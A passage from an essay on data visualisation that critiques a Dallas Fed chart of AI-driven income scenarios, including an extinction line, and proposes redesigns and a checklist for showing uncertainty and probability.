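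The case also weakens the complaint that scenarios escape scrutiny. Within four days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg covered. Citrini had described how events would lead from office jobs to consumer spending to share prices, so critics could dispute each step. The purple line in the Dallas chart shows no such steps. If scrutiny is the aim, the chart needed more detail about how extinction might happen, even though detail also makes a story more gripping.

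### Choices that mislead on the Dallas chart

The image contradicts the text in several ways, the simplest being line thickness. All four lines look equally solid, although the article calls one more reasonable and gives two little weight. Making thickness proportional to probability isn't practical, because if a line with a 97% weight were three millimetres thick, a line with a 1% weight would be 0.03 millimetres thick, thinner than a human hair. Dashes are no better, judging by Joslyn and Savelli's attempts.

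The vertical axis misleads readers more because it has to extend far enough to include the red line. On a chart ten centimetres high that reaches $500,000, the green line ends 0.7 millimetres above the orange one. That gap represents the $3,400 a year that Wynne and Derr describe as "not trivial". A reader comparing the lines by eye would conclude that the authors expect AI to have no effect.

Economists often plot long-run growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. Such an axis would straighten the historical line and bring the red line closer to the others. The green line would still end only about 0.6 millimetres above the trend if the axis ran from the income of 1870 to $500,000. The purple line could not be drawn down to zero, because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

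According to Richey's description, the chart also shows the collapse just after 2027, while the article places it only "at some finite point in the near future". A line has to turn at a specific date, and readers can hardly avoid seeing that date as a prediction. If 2028 passes normally, some will conclude that the scenario was wrong. A shaded band across several decades would at least show that the timing is uncertain.

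The Dallas chart's colours are a smaller source of confusion, because red stands for limitless abundance and purple for the end of humanity. In the studies that Joslyn and Savelli review, people often take red to mean the greatest danger and agree much less about the order of other colours.

Moving the disclaimer and the judgement about evidence from the article onto the chart would have a limited effect, because many people misread a bracket even with a prominent key beside it. Caveats that address one particular mistake have worked better. In a hurricane study, fewer people thought that the storm was growing after reading that the cone's width does not show the storm's size. The equivalent for the Dallas chart would be a label among the lines, such as "These four futures are not equally likely".

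### Redesign with stated probabilities

One way to repair the chart is to keep all four lines and print a probability range at the end of each. For the purple line, the tournament's two medians give a range of roughly 0.1% to 1% by 2050, if the risk is spread evenly over the years. Joslyn and Savelli report that people understood a rain forecast better when it also gave the chance of no rain, so the label could read "Extinction by 2050: 0.1–1%. No extinction: 99–99.9%." The label should also name the source and year of the estimates. For the red line, Wynne and Derr would have to supply their own range or borrow forecasts of a related event, such as growth above some threshold.

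This version meets the demand Stephen Schneider made in the dispute over climate scenarios, that experts say how likely their scenarios are. It also stops readers from inferring a one-in-four chance. But it obscures the quality of the evidence, because a printed range looks like a measurement even when it comes from a few dozen people's judgement. Many people also treat every value in a range as about equally likely. This range's midpoint is about 0.55%, roughly four times the superforecasters' estimate, so the label would shift readers' estimates towards the experts' without giving a reason.

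The ranges must also be consistent with each other. Grounds and colleagues found that when people judged the chances of different outcomes separately, their answers added up to more than 100%. An author who fills in four labels one at a time could easily make the same mistake.

A more ambitious version would replace the four lines with 1,000 faint ones, of which between one and ten fall to zero. Readers could then judge probabilities by counting lines, as they do with storm tracks. But the economists would need a full distribution of ordinary outcomes, which they don't have, and readers' attention would still go to the few lines that fall to zero.

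### Redesign with a separate panel

The alternative is to take the extreme cases off the income axis, so that the main panel needs to reach only about $180,000. It could include the trend, the green line, Goldman Sachs's middle estimate at $132,000, the path based on Moll and Imas at $167,000 and a failed AI boom at about $108,500. A ten-centimetre chart would show the green line's gain as a small but visible rise of almost two millimetres. Readers would also see the range over which economists mostly disagree, which the Dallas chart leaves blank.

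A second panel of the same width would describe the extreme cases in words. The entry for abundance might say that income could exceed $500,000 if machines learned to do almost all work and research. The entry for extinction would replace the income figure with the condition (machines surpass people before anyone can control them), the kind of evidence behind it, and either a probability range or a statement that the authors have none.

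This design follows the experimental finding that words and numbers alone nearly eliminated the misreading, and it removes both the stretched axis and the invented date. Its weakness is that people can crop it. Someone who wants a sober chart would copy only the main panel, which leaves out extinction, while someone who wants attention would copy only the other panel. The separation also hides that the gains and the danger come from the same technology, and it requires someone to choose a boundary between ordinary and extreme futures. A future with $250,000 per person would fit in neither panel.

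For a publication like the Dallas Fed's, the separate panel seems the better choice, with a probability range in the text if the authors can defend one. The authors wanted to make a point about modest gains, and readers can see those gains only in this version. The first design would be more useful in a report about extinction risk itself.

Researchers should test either version on readers before publishing it. Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking people what a picture means before telling them that it shows uncertainty, because mentioning uncertainty can give the answer away. Researchers could show the original chart and the two redesigns to separate groups, then ask what income the authors expect in 2050 and how likely they think extinction is. Each person should see only one chart, because answering these questions will change how they read the next one.

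### A checklist for any chart of this kind

1. Where does each line come from: data, a model, someone's published expectation, or the person who drew it?
2. Is there a probability and a time period for every extreme line, or at least a stated condition? If one line is "central" or "reasonable", how likely are the others?
3. Could someone who sees only the image tell which futures the authors take seriously?
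4. Which line determines the height of the axis, and are the differences between the ordinary lines still visible?
5. Does the lowest point on the axis mean anything for the scenario that reaches it?
6. Who chose the date of any sudden rise or fall, and would the argument change if it came twenty years later?
7. Which plausible futures lie in the gaps between the lines, and which have no line at all?
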